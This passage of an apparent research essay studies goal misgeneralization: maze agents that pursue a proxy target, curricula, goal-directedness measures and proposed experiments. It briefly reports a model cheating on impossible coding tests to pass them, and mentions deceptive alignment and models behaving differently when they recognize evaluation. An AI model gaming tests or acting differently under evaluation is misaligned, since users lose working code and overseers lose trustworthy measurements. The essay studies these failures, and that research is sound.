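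The researchers trained the mouse for 50 million steps, then showed GPT-4 Turbo examples of its behaviour and asked how the training might fail to teach the right goal. In 80% of queries, its answer identified that the training could not separate the cheese from its location. It suggested moving the cheese. They then put the mouse in mazes with cheese in random places, recorded 158 attempts, and had GPT-4 compare 1,800 pairs of them. From these comparisons they trained a reward model, a network that predicts which behaviour GPT-4 would prefer. The mouse then trained for another 25 million steps in the original mazes, with this reward model in place of the original reward.

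The researchers repeated the experiment, varying the size of the region where the cheese could appear. For seven sizes, the mouse found cheese in new places more often than a mouse trained only with the original reward. It did no better at size 1, where the cheese was always in the same spot. The reward model gave more reward for going to the cheese than for going to the corner, but in those mazes the mouse did both at once. Better feedback about the goal had no effect unless the training included levels where that feedback changed what the mouse should do.

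GPT-4's suggestion may be more useful to a curriculum than its feedback. ACCEL could create its own distinguishing levels once it was allowed to move the cheese, but a designer has to think of this. A language model could suggest which features to vary. This maze was an easy test, though, because the prompt asked about this kind of failure and the problem was well known from papers that GPT-4 may have seen in training.

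Developers can also use language to influence which goal a language model learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on artificial documents about a model spec, a description of how a model should behave. They did this after general training on text and before training on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on the same examples could adopt different values if their earlier documents described different specs. In Bayesian terms, the documents seem to change the prior, so the same evidence leads to a different conclusion. The method also substantially reduced harmful behaviour by models acting as agents.

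OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. Training one model on documents about well-behaved AI improved its behaviour in tests that resembled the documents. But in more realistic conversations and agent tasks, it behaved about as well as a model trained on documents about badly behaved AI. The difference in results may come from the models, documents or later training. Together, the results suggest that describing the intended goal can affect how a model generalizes, but the effect may not extend to the situations where developers need it.

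### Millidge's case that alignment generalizes further

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that alignment probably generalizes further than capabilities, the opposite of Soares's claim. He meant that an AI system can learn to judge what people would want in unfamiliar situations more easily than it can learn to bring those outcomes about.

One reason to think broader competence helps is that a reward model is often just a small addition to a large model that already understands text, and it takes far less effort to train than the model's other abilities. Language models also learn a great deal about human values from ordinary writing. In the maze experiment, GPT-4 could not solve the mazes itself but gave useful judgements about the mouse's attempts, which fits this argument. But an agent can find behaviour that a reward model overrates, so a model that judges ordinary behaviour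 well may still misjudge behaviour optimized to score highly.

Millidge also argued that uncertainty is easier to handle when judging than when acting. A system that isn't sure whether an outcome is good can treat it as bad and avoid it, while a system that isn't sure how to achieve something has to explore. This caution helps only if the system recognizes its uncertainty. The mouse that runs to the corner may confidently expect a reward there, in which case caution would not stop it.

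His third reason is that checking is generally easier than producing. It usually takes less work to check a proof than to discover one, and people can often tell whether a situation would be good without knowing how to create it. However, a proof can be checked against agreed rules, whereas judging a plan may require predicting consequences that are as hard to foresee as the plan was to devise.

Millidge's other two reasons are observations about people. He thought that most human problems arise because people don't know what they want or can't achieve it, and that few arise because people mistake bad situations for good ones. He added that young children know what they want long before they can get it. But in most of these examples, people are judging outcomes by their own wants. A mouse that wants to reach the corner could be equally good at judging whether it has arrived. Millidge's conclusion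 follows only if the system judges outcomes by the values people intended.

Critics of this view argue, like Soares, that almost every task rewards accurate beliefs and effective planning. They say that caring about what the developers intended helps only where it leads to different behaviour than other goals would, and that mistakes in the reward can penalise it. The two sides are also partly addressing different questions. Millidge compares judging outcomes with achieving them, whereas Soares asks whether a system will still act on good values when its abilities take it into new situations. A system could judge very well what people want and still act on something else.

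### Knowing the goal and acting on it

Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, responded in his 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care* to the idea that any AI smart enough to be dangerous would be smart enough to understand what people meant. He accepted that it might understand them perfectly, but argued that it would act on that understanding only if its developers had made it do so. They would have to do this before the AI was clever enough to help them.

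Training could reward a system only for satisfying the literal words of a request, so a system that cares enough to follow those words would not necessarily care about their obvious meaning, although some people argue that it would. Others point out that modern language models usually interpret requests sensibly and try to do what the user meant. This is good evidence that developers can train a model to act on its understanding. But developers train these models specifically to follow instructions, so their behavior does not show that understanding alone is enough.

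The model with skill $k$ and proxy share $g$ can include this gap. Let $i$ be the probability that an agent works out the intended goal in a distinguishing level, and $w$ the probability that it then acts on it. If it heads for the proxy in all other cases, then

$$g = 1 - i\,w.$$

Suppose that broader training raises $i$ from 0.5 to 0.95 and $k$ from 0.5 to 0.9. If the agent always acts on what it has worked out ($w = 1$), its proxy return $gk$ falls from 0.25 to about 0.05. If it acts on it only a tenth of the time ($w = 0.1$), its proxy return rises from about 0.48 to 0.81. The same gains in skill and understanding can therefore support either the optimistic view or the worry, depending on $w$.

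Training can raise $w$ when the agent loses reward by not using information it has. The experiments with good results all met this condition. The Adaptive Agent earned more reward by using the rules it had discovered, the Overcooked agents shared their partners' rewards, and davinci's training favoured the label that matched the intended feature. None of these experiments gave an agent a strong proxy goal and then measured whether better inference made it abandon that goal.

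An accurate regret score would be useful here because it depends on what an agent does. If a mouse can tell that the cheese is at the bottom right but runs to the top-left corner anyway, its regret is as high as if it didn't know where the cheese was. A regret-based curriculum would keep selecting that maze until the mouse acted on its knowledge. A test of whether the mouse could detect the cheese would not reveal this failure.

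Training levels on which the proxy and the intended goal reward the same behavior do not teach an agent to pursue the intended goal, however well it understands the difference. Even levels that separate the two goals may not do so if the agent is deceptively aligned. A faulty reward can push the agent further toward the proxy. When GPT-5 cheated on the impossible coding tasks of Zhong and colleagues, it may sometimes have missed the contradiction between the tests and the specification, but a lack of instructions was not the problem. If training rewards a model for passing tests and not for stopping to ask, getting better at working out what earns reward will lead it away from what the user wanted.

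## Experiments that could tell the two outcomes apart

A mouse with an average return of 0.2 in distinguishing mazes may be a poor navigator with the right goal or a good navigator with the wrong one. In the model with skill $k$ and proxy share $g$, true return is $(1-g)k$, so $k=0.2$ with $g=0$ gives the same return as $k=0.8$ with $g=0.75$. More navigation practice would help the poor navigator find more cheese, while the good navigator would mostly get better at reaching the wrong target.

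Measuring proxy return narrows the possibilities, but not enough if the mouse is better at reaching one target than the other. Two returns cannot then determine all three unknowns, which are the mouse's skill at reaching the cheese, its skill at reaching the proxy target, and its proxy share. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured both returns but not the mouse's skill at reaching each target. The tests and experiments below are proposals, except where a named study has already run them.

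### Skill for each target and the choice between them

The cheese-and-dish task, where the dish is the proxy target, suits these measurements because an episode ends when the mouse reaches either object. After training, researchers could put the mouse in solvable mazes that contain only cheese or only a dish. Its success rates in the two kinds of maze would estimate its skill at reaching the cheese, $k_C$, and the dish, $k_D$.

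They would then put the cheese and the dish in different places in the same maze and record which one the mouse reaches first, if either, as Brown and Young did with their coloured shapes. If the mouse reaches the cheese first in a fraction $p_C$ of mazes and the dish first in a fraction $p_D$, its proxy share is

$$g=\frac{p_D/k_D}{p_D/k_D+p_C/k_C}.$$

In the earlier example of a mouse with unequal skills, this formula gives the correct proxy share of 0.5 instead of 0.75. The two adjusted fractions, $p_D/k_D$ and $p_C/k_C$, should also add up to about 1. A much smaller sum would mean the mouse often heads for neither object or navigates worse when both are present.

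Mazes with a single object can make a mouse seem worse at navigating than it is. If a maze contains only cheese, a mouse that pursues only dishes may wander about, even though it might reach the cheese easily if it had a reason to.

Researchers can also look at where the mouse turns instead of where it ends up. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, using a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained on mazes with cheese near the top-right corner. These mazes had no loops, so the mouse had only one direct route to the cheese and one to the corner. Mini and colleagues called the square where the two routes split the "decision square". The mouse's turn there gives some evidence of its target, even if the mouse gets lost later. The random walls in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes leave loops, so this test would need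 a different maze generator.

The two objects should be equally far from the decision square, both in a straight line and in number of steps. Mini and colleagues found that the mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, so always predicting that it would was right that often. A prediction based on three distances was right in 82.4% of cases. The mouse went to the cheese more often when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. Each maze should also appear a second time with the objects swapped, in case the mouse prefers one direction.

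### Extra steps and retraining

At equal distances, a mouse may choose the dish nearly every time and still have only a weak preference for it. Researchers could measure the strength of the preference by moving the dish further away. If $x$ is the number of extra steps to the dish, a simple curve for the mouse's choices is

$$P(\text{dish})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-bx)}}.$$

The mouse is equally likely to choose the dish or the cheese when $x=a/b$. Two mice with $a=2$ would both choose the dish 88% of the time at equal distances. But if the first has $b=0.25$ and the second has $b=0.05$, the first will prefer the dish until it takes 8 more steps to reach than the cheese, and the second until it takes 40 more.

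The longer routes should have no extra dead ends, or the result will partly reflect skill rather than preference. How strongly a detour indicates a preference also depends on how much training penalized delay. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, delay barely reduced the reward, so the mice had little reason to prefer a nearby target. Brown and Young subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every step, so an 8-step detour in their mazes would be stronger evidence of a preference.

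Retraining would help show whether a mouse that ignores the cheese can reach it. Researchers would copy the trained mouse, reward the copy for reaching cheese in mazes where the cheese and dish are apart, and count how many training mazes it needs before it reaches the cheese before the dish in 90% of new mazes. If it needs far fewer than an untrained network, the original mouse already had most of the skill, and Shah and colleagues would call it capable of the intended task.

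A slow switch could mean that the old goal is persistent or that the network has lost some of its general ability to learn. To tell these apart, researchers could train another copy to reach a third object that was absent from the original training. If the mouse learns to reach the new object quickly but switches to the cheese slowly, it probably has a persistent preference for the dish. If it learns both slowly, it may have lost some of its ability to learn.

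### Goal representations inside the network

Mini and colleagues also looked for the mouse's goals inside its 3.5-million-parameter network. About halfway through, the network produces 128 grids of numbers, called channels, which each roughly correspond to a map of the maze. By looking at these channels, they found 11 that marked the location of the cheese.

A network can contain information that it doesn't use, so the researchers tested whether these channels affected the mouse's behaviour. They replaced the 11 grids with ones recorded in another maze. The most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influenced the mouse mainly through the position of the cheese, and more weakly through other features of the maze.

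They could also redirect the mouse without retraining it. Setting one of the 32,768 numbers in these grids to a high value often made the mouse ignore the real cheese and go to the corresponding part of the maze. This didn't work everywhere, and it worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the cheese itself had a stronger effect than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese.

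Researchers could repeat these tests on mice trained with and without a curriculum. If a mouse runs to the dish but its network still tracks the cheese, it has the information it needs to reach the cheese but doesn't act on it. A curriculum that corrected its goal might strengthen the effect of the cheese channels on its moves. If the curriculum only improved navigation, we would expect the mouse to reach the dish more often while the cheese channels affected its moves about as much as before.

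Such evidence would be hard to interpret without the behavioural tests. Mini and colleagues mainly studied one network, and their interventions had uneven effects. Subtracting the activity pattern associated with cheese made the mouse pursue cheese less, but adding the pattern did not make the mouse pursue it more. Adding a similar pattern for the top-right corner attracted the mouse to that corner, but subtracting it did not repel the mouse. A mouse that responds weakly to such an edit may therefore still have the corresponding goal.

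### Formal measures of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a measure that uses only behaviour. It compares two ways of predicting an agent's actions. One assumes that the agent pursues a certain goal with some degree of success and is otherwise as random as possible. The other gives every action the same probability. If $\pi^*$ ranges over the policies that fit the first description, and $n$ is the number of possible actions, the agent's goal-directedness is

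$$\max_{\pi^*}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\big(\ln\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)-\ln\tfrac1n\big)\Big],$$

where $a_t$ is the agent's action in situation $s_t$. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

So the measure combines skill with choice of goal. Suppose a mouse always aims for the dish but makes mistakes and turns the right way only 80% of the time. If practice raises this to 95%, its score for pursuing the dish rises from 0.19 to 0.49, even though its goal hasn't changed. MacDermott and colleagues found the same effect in a small grid world, where the score fell towards zero as they made the agent act at random more often.

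For this question, it would be more useful to calculate separate scores for the dish and the cheese on the same test mazes. The two scores are equal if the cheese is always on the dish. They are also equal if the cheese is always on the opposite side, because the measure counts systematically avoiding a target as goal-directed too, although MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving avoidance a negative sign. If each object's side is instead random and independent of the other's, a mouse that follows only the dish scores zero for the cheese.

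If researchers don't know which goal to test, they can use the method to search a class of possible goals for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. This could reveal a proxy nobody had thought of. But the search may miss the best goal, its result depends on which features of the environment it includes, and it takes a lot of computation in large environments. The score also reflects behaviour only in the situations tested, so two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one different move at the start leads them to different parts of the environment.

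In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They infer a model's capabilities from smaller subtasks, then test it on full tasks that combine gathering information, thinking and carrying out a plan. If, for example, a model's subtask results implied that it could complete 80% of the full tasks but it completed only 50%, the difference would suggest that it wasn't fully using its abilities. They found that most models were not fully goal-directed.

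This is close to what the mouse experiments need. Dividing a mouse's true return in mazes with both objects by its skill at reaching the cheese gives $(1-g)k_C/k_C=1-g$. But a language model may fall short of its abilities because it made too little effort rather than because it pursued another goal, so the shortfall alone does not show that it has a proxy goal.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. It finds conceptual and technical problems in MacDermott and colleagues' definition, and says that looking for goals inside a network is also difficult because researchers have to decide what counts as a goal. This is a good reason not to treat any single score as a measure of how strongly an agent holds a goal. But comparing curricula only requires researchers to choose the two targets and the test mazes in advance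 and measure every agent in the same way.

### An experiment on three training methods

The main experiment would compare domain randomization with two versions of ACCEL. One version would edit only walls and starting positions, and the other could also move the cheese and the dish. Each method would train agents with $\alpha$, the fraction of generated levels that are distinguishing, set to 0, 0.001 or 0.01, for a total of nine conditions.

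Abdel Sadek and colleagues have already trained agents under similar conditions. The new experiment would measure skill and proxy share separately and use harder mazes, because mice trained with domain randomization had little room to improve in the original ones. Researchers could adjust the mazes in a short pilot until mice trained this way succeed in about 60% of ordinary levels. Both objects should be reachable in all the test mazes.

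Researchers would give all agents the same network, reward and number of training updates, and save copies of each agent at regular intervals. With Abdel Sadek and colleagues' settings, ACCEL spends about 400 million further steps testing levels for every 200 million steps of updates, or about 600 million in total. To compare efficiency more fairly, researchers would also extend domain randomization to 600 million steps.

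After the same amount of training, the curriculum's mice may differ from the others only because they learned faster. Researchers should therefore also compare saved copies of the mice at equal skill, for example the first copy from each run that succeeds in 60% of ordinary mazes. They should choose a skill level that nearly all runs reach, since dropping the slower runs could bias the comparison.

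The table shows what different hypotheses predict for a curriculum, relative to domain randomization.

| Effect of the curriculum | Skill, equal training | Proxy share, equal training | Proxy return, equal training | Proxy share, equal skill | Proxy return, equal skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improves only skill | Higher | Same | Higher | Same | Same |
| Improves skill and partly corrects the goal | Higher | Slightly lower | Higher | Lower | Lower |
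| Mostly corrects the goal | Same or higher | Much lower | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Steers training away from levels that expose the wrong goal | Same or higher | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher |

After equal training, proxy return rises whether the curriculum leaves the agent's goal unchanged or partly corrects it. Researchers can tell these outcomes apart by comparing copies of the agent that are equally skilled.

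The clearest test of the worry is at $\alpha=0$, where neither domain randomization nor the curriculum that edits only walls and starting positions can expose the wrong goal. If the curriculum raises skill and leaves the proxy share unchanged, it has made the mouse better at pursuing the proxy. This would show that the problem can occur, but it would show this only for training in which no level could have corrected the goal.

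At $\alpha=0.001$, levels that expose the mouse's wrong goal are available but rare. The earlier results suggest that this curriculum will find and repeat them, while domain randomization will leave many mice heading for the dish. If the curriculum's mice became more skilled and their proxy share stayed high even then, that would be much stronger evidence for the worry. At $\alpha=0.01$, domain randomization should also correct the goal, as it did in the original dish task. If it doesn't, the new mazes may be too hard for the mouse to learn from these levels.

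The curriculum that can move both objects should produce a low proxy share at all three values of $\alpha$. But this alone would not show that selecting levels by regret caused the low share. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version, the last edit put the cheese and dish in new random places, so almost every edited maze was distinguishing before any selection. An additional condition should make the same edits but select levels at random. If its mice had an equally low proxy share, the edits would explain the result.

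Researchers should also record how often each curriculum trains the mouse on distinguishing levels. If the proxy share stays high, this record would show whether the mouse rarely trained on such levels or trained on many and learned little from them.

### Variation between training runs

Changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training, can change which goal an agent learns. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found this in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze and tested them in over 10 million episodes. The agents could learn to pursue a target's colour or its shape, and their preference could change with the seed. Some seeds also produced agents that behaved very differently from the rest in new situations.

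Researchers comparing training methods should therefore count each run as one observation, however many mazes they test the trained mouse in. Suppose there are 25 runs per method, each tested in 256 mazes, and the average proxy share is 0.5. If the proxy share varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of the average is $0.25/\sqrt{25}=0.05$. Wrongly treating all 6,400 choices as independent would give a standard error of about 0.006, an eighth as large.

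Existing experiments leave much of this variation unmeasured. Brown and Young trained each agent with one seed, although they argue that their many combinations of colours and shapes partly make up for this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used eight seeds per condition in the corner task and three in their test of longer training.

The number of runs needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For two groups with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a true difference of $\delta$, the usual approximation for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level is

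$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

To detect a fall in proxy share from 0.5 to 0.3 with $\sigma=0.25$, each condition needs

$$n=\frac{2\times7.84\times0.0625}{0.04}\approx25$$

runs. Nine conditions therefore need 225 runs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report about 80 minutes on one A100 graphics processor (GPU) for each curriculum run in the cheese tasks, so 225 runs would take at most 300 GPU-hours. Domain randomization took only 40 minutes, which lowers the total to about 250. Extending domain randomization to 600 million steps would add about 100 GPU-hours, and the random-selection condition would add about 33 for each value of $\alpha$. Larger mazes would presumably make every run slower.

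The standard deviation of 0.25 is a guess. If each mouse always chooses the same object, so that every proxy share is 0 or 1, the comparison would need about 90 runs per condition. Researchers could first train eight mice per condition, estimate the variation, and decide how many more to train. Detecting a fall in proxy share from 0.5 to 0.4 would take about 98 runs per condition with a standard deviation of 0.25.

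If a curriculum improves only skill, proxy share should not change, which is harder to establish than a large change. With 25 runs per condition, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 0.14 either side of the estimate, so an estimated difference of zero would still be consistent with a modest correction of the goal. Narrowing the interval to 0.05 on each side would take about 190 runs per condition. Researchers could do this for the two most important conditions at $\alpha=0$ with about 380 GPU-hours.

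### True, missing and misleading evidence about the goal

A second experiment would test whether a curriculum teaches a mouse to work out which object gives points. It would use the earlier set-up with ten trips per episode and the same chances of a point, but each maze would also have a lamp that lights up next to one of the objects. In training, the lamp would light up next to the right object in 99% of mazes.

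The trained mouse would then enter mazes where the lamp was correct, off or wrong, and each object would be the correct one equally often. The table gives the expected points per episode for three simple policies, assuming the mouse always reaches the object it heads for. When the lamp is off, the mouse that relies on it is assumed to pick one object and stay with it.

| Policy | Lamp right | Lamp off | Lamp wrong |
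|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to the same object | 4.75 | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Go to the object next to the lamp on every trip | 9.00 | 4.75 | 0.50 |
| Follow the lamp once, then switch objects if there was no point | 8.24 | 8.00 | 7.77 |

If researchers tested the mice only with accurate lamps, the mouse that trusts the lamp completely would look best, even though it does worst when the lamp is wrong. Shah and colleagues ran a similar test of MEDAL-ADR with different partners, but they included no agents trained in other ways.

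As with the rare dish mazes earlier, a regret-based curriculum with accurate scores should select the mazes with a misleading lamp, since a mouse that trusts the lamp completely loses 8.5 points in each. If the curriculum teaches better inference, its mice should score higher when the lamp is wrong and still do well when it is right. A curriculum that showed too many misleading lamps might instead teach the mouse to go to the unlit object, and that mouse would do very well when the lamp was wrong but badly when it was right.

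A low score could still mean either that the mouse hadn't worked out the goal or that it had and went elsewhere anyway. To tell which, researchers could freeze the mouse's network after its first trip with the lamp off and train a small separate network to predict the right object from its internal activity. If the information is there, the separate network should predict the object about as well as the reward from that trip allows. If it does, but the mouse keeps going to the same object whatever happens, the mouse has the information and isn't acting on it. Researchers could then use the swapping method of Mini and colleagues to test whether that activity affects the mouse's choices.

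### Early and late correction

A third experiment would vary when the mouse sees distinguishing levels during training. Over 200 million steps of domain randomization, it trains on about 1.56 million levels, of which about 1,560 are distinguishing at $\alpha=0.001$. One group of mice would get all of the distinguishing levels in the first third of training, one in the last third, and one evenly throughout. Every mouse would get the same number of distinguishing levels and the same amount of training.

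| Hypothesis | Final proxy share |
|---|---|
| Goals learned early tend to persist | Lowest after early correction |
| Recent training matters most | Lowest after late correction |
| Only the number of distinguishing levels matters | About the same in all groups |

Copies of the mouse saved during training would show how it reached its final state. If its proxy return fell after late correction, measuring skill and proxy share separately would show whether its goal had changed or it had temporarily lost skill when the new levels appeared.

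Before the three schedules start, all groups could train on ordinary mazes until they succeed in 30% of them, so that the early distinguishing levels aren't wasted on untrained agents. Researchers could also give copies of the early and late groups the same short retraining on a new object to check whether the late group had lost some ability to learn.

With 25 runs per group, domain randomization would take about 50 GPU-hours. If the experiment were repeated with a curriculum, a mouse that met distinguishing levels early could keep practising on stored and edited copies of them until the end of training. To preserve the schedule, researchers would have to delete these levels and their copies from the buffer after the first third.

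### Applying the designs to language models

For a language model that writes software, passing the tests can stand in for reaching the dish, and following the instructions for reaching the cheese. The impossible tasks of Zhong and colleagues resemble a maze where only the dish is reachable. To measure which goal a model chooses, researchers would need tasks that it can pass either honestly or by cheating, with roughly equal effort. They could measure its skill at honest work by making the tests impossible to edit or detect, and its skill at cheating by explicitly telling it to pass the tests by any means.

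Researchers could then train copies of one model with different rules for selecting tasks and compare them both after equal training and at equal skill, as with the mice. The reward would have to come from a reliable check of whether the program follows the instructions. If cheating earned reward, the experiment would instead test whether a curriculum teaches reward hacking.

Some of the mouse measurements would be harder to transfer to software tasks. Nobody can calculate exact regret for most of these tasks, though comparing a result with the best of many attempts gives a rough estimate. Effort is also harder to match than distance in a maze. MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would reveal little, so a formal measure would have to use outcomes such as whether the program works or whether the tests have changed.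 A capable model may also recognize when it is being evaluated and behave differently at other times.

Training 25 large models from scratch for every condition would cost far too much, so researchers could instead start 25 shorter reinforcement-learning runs from one small pretrained model. This would measure how much results vary between runs but not whether a different pretrained model would respond the same way, so they should repeat the main comparison with at least a few other pretrained models.
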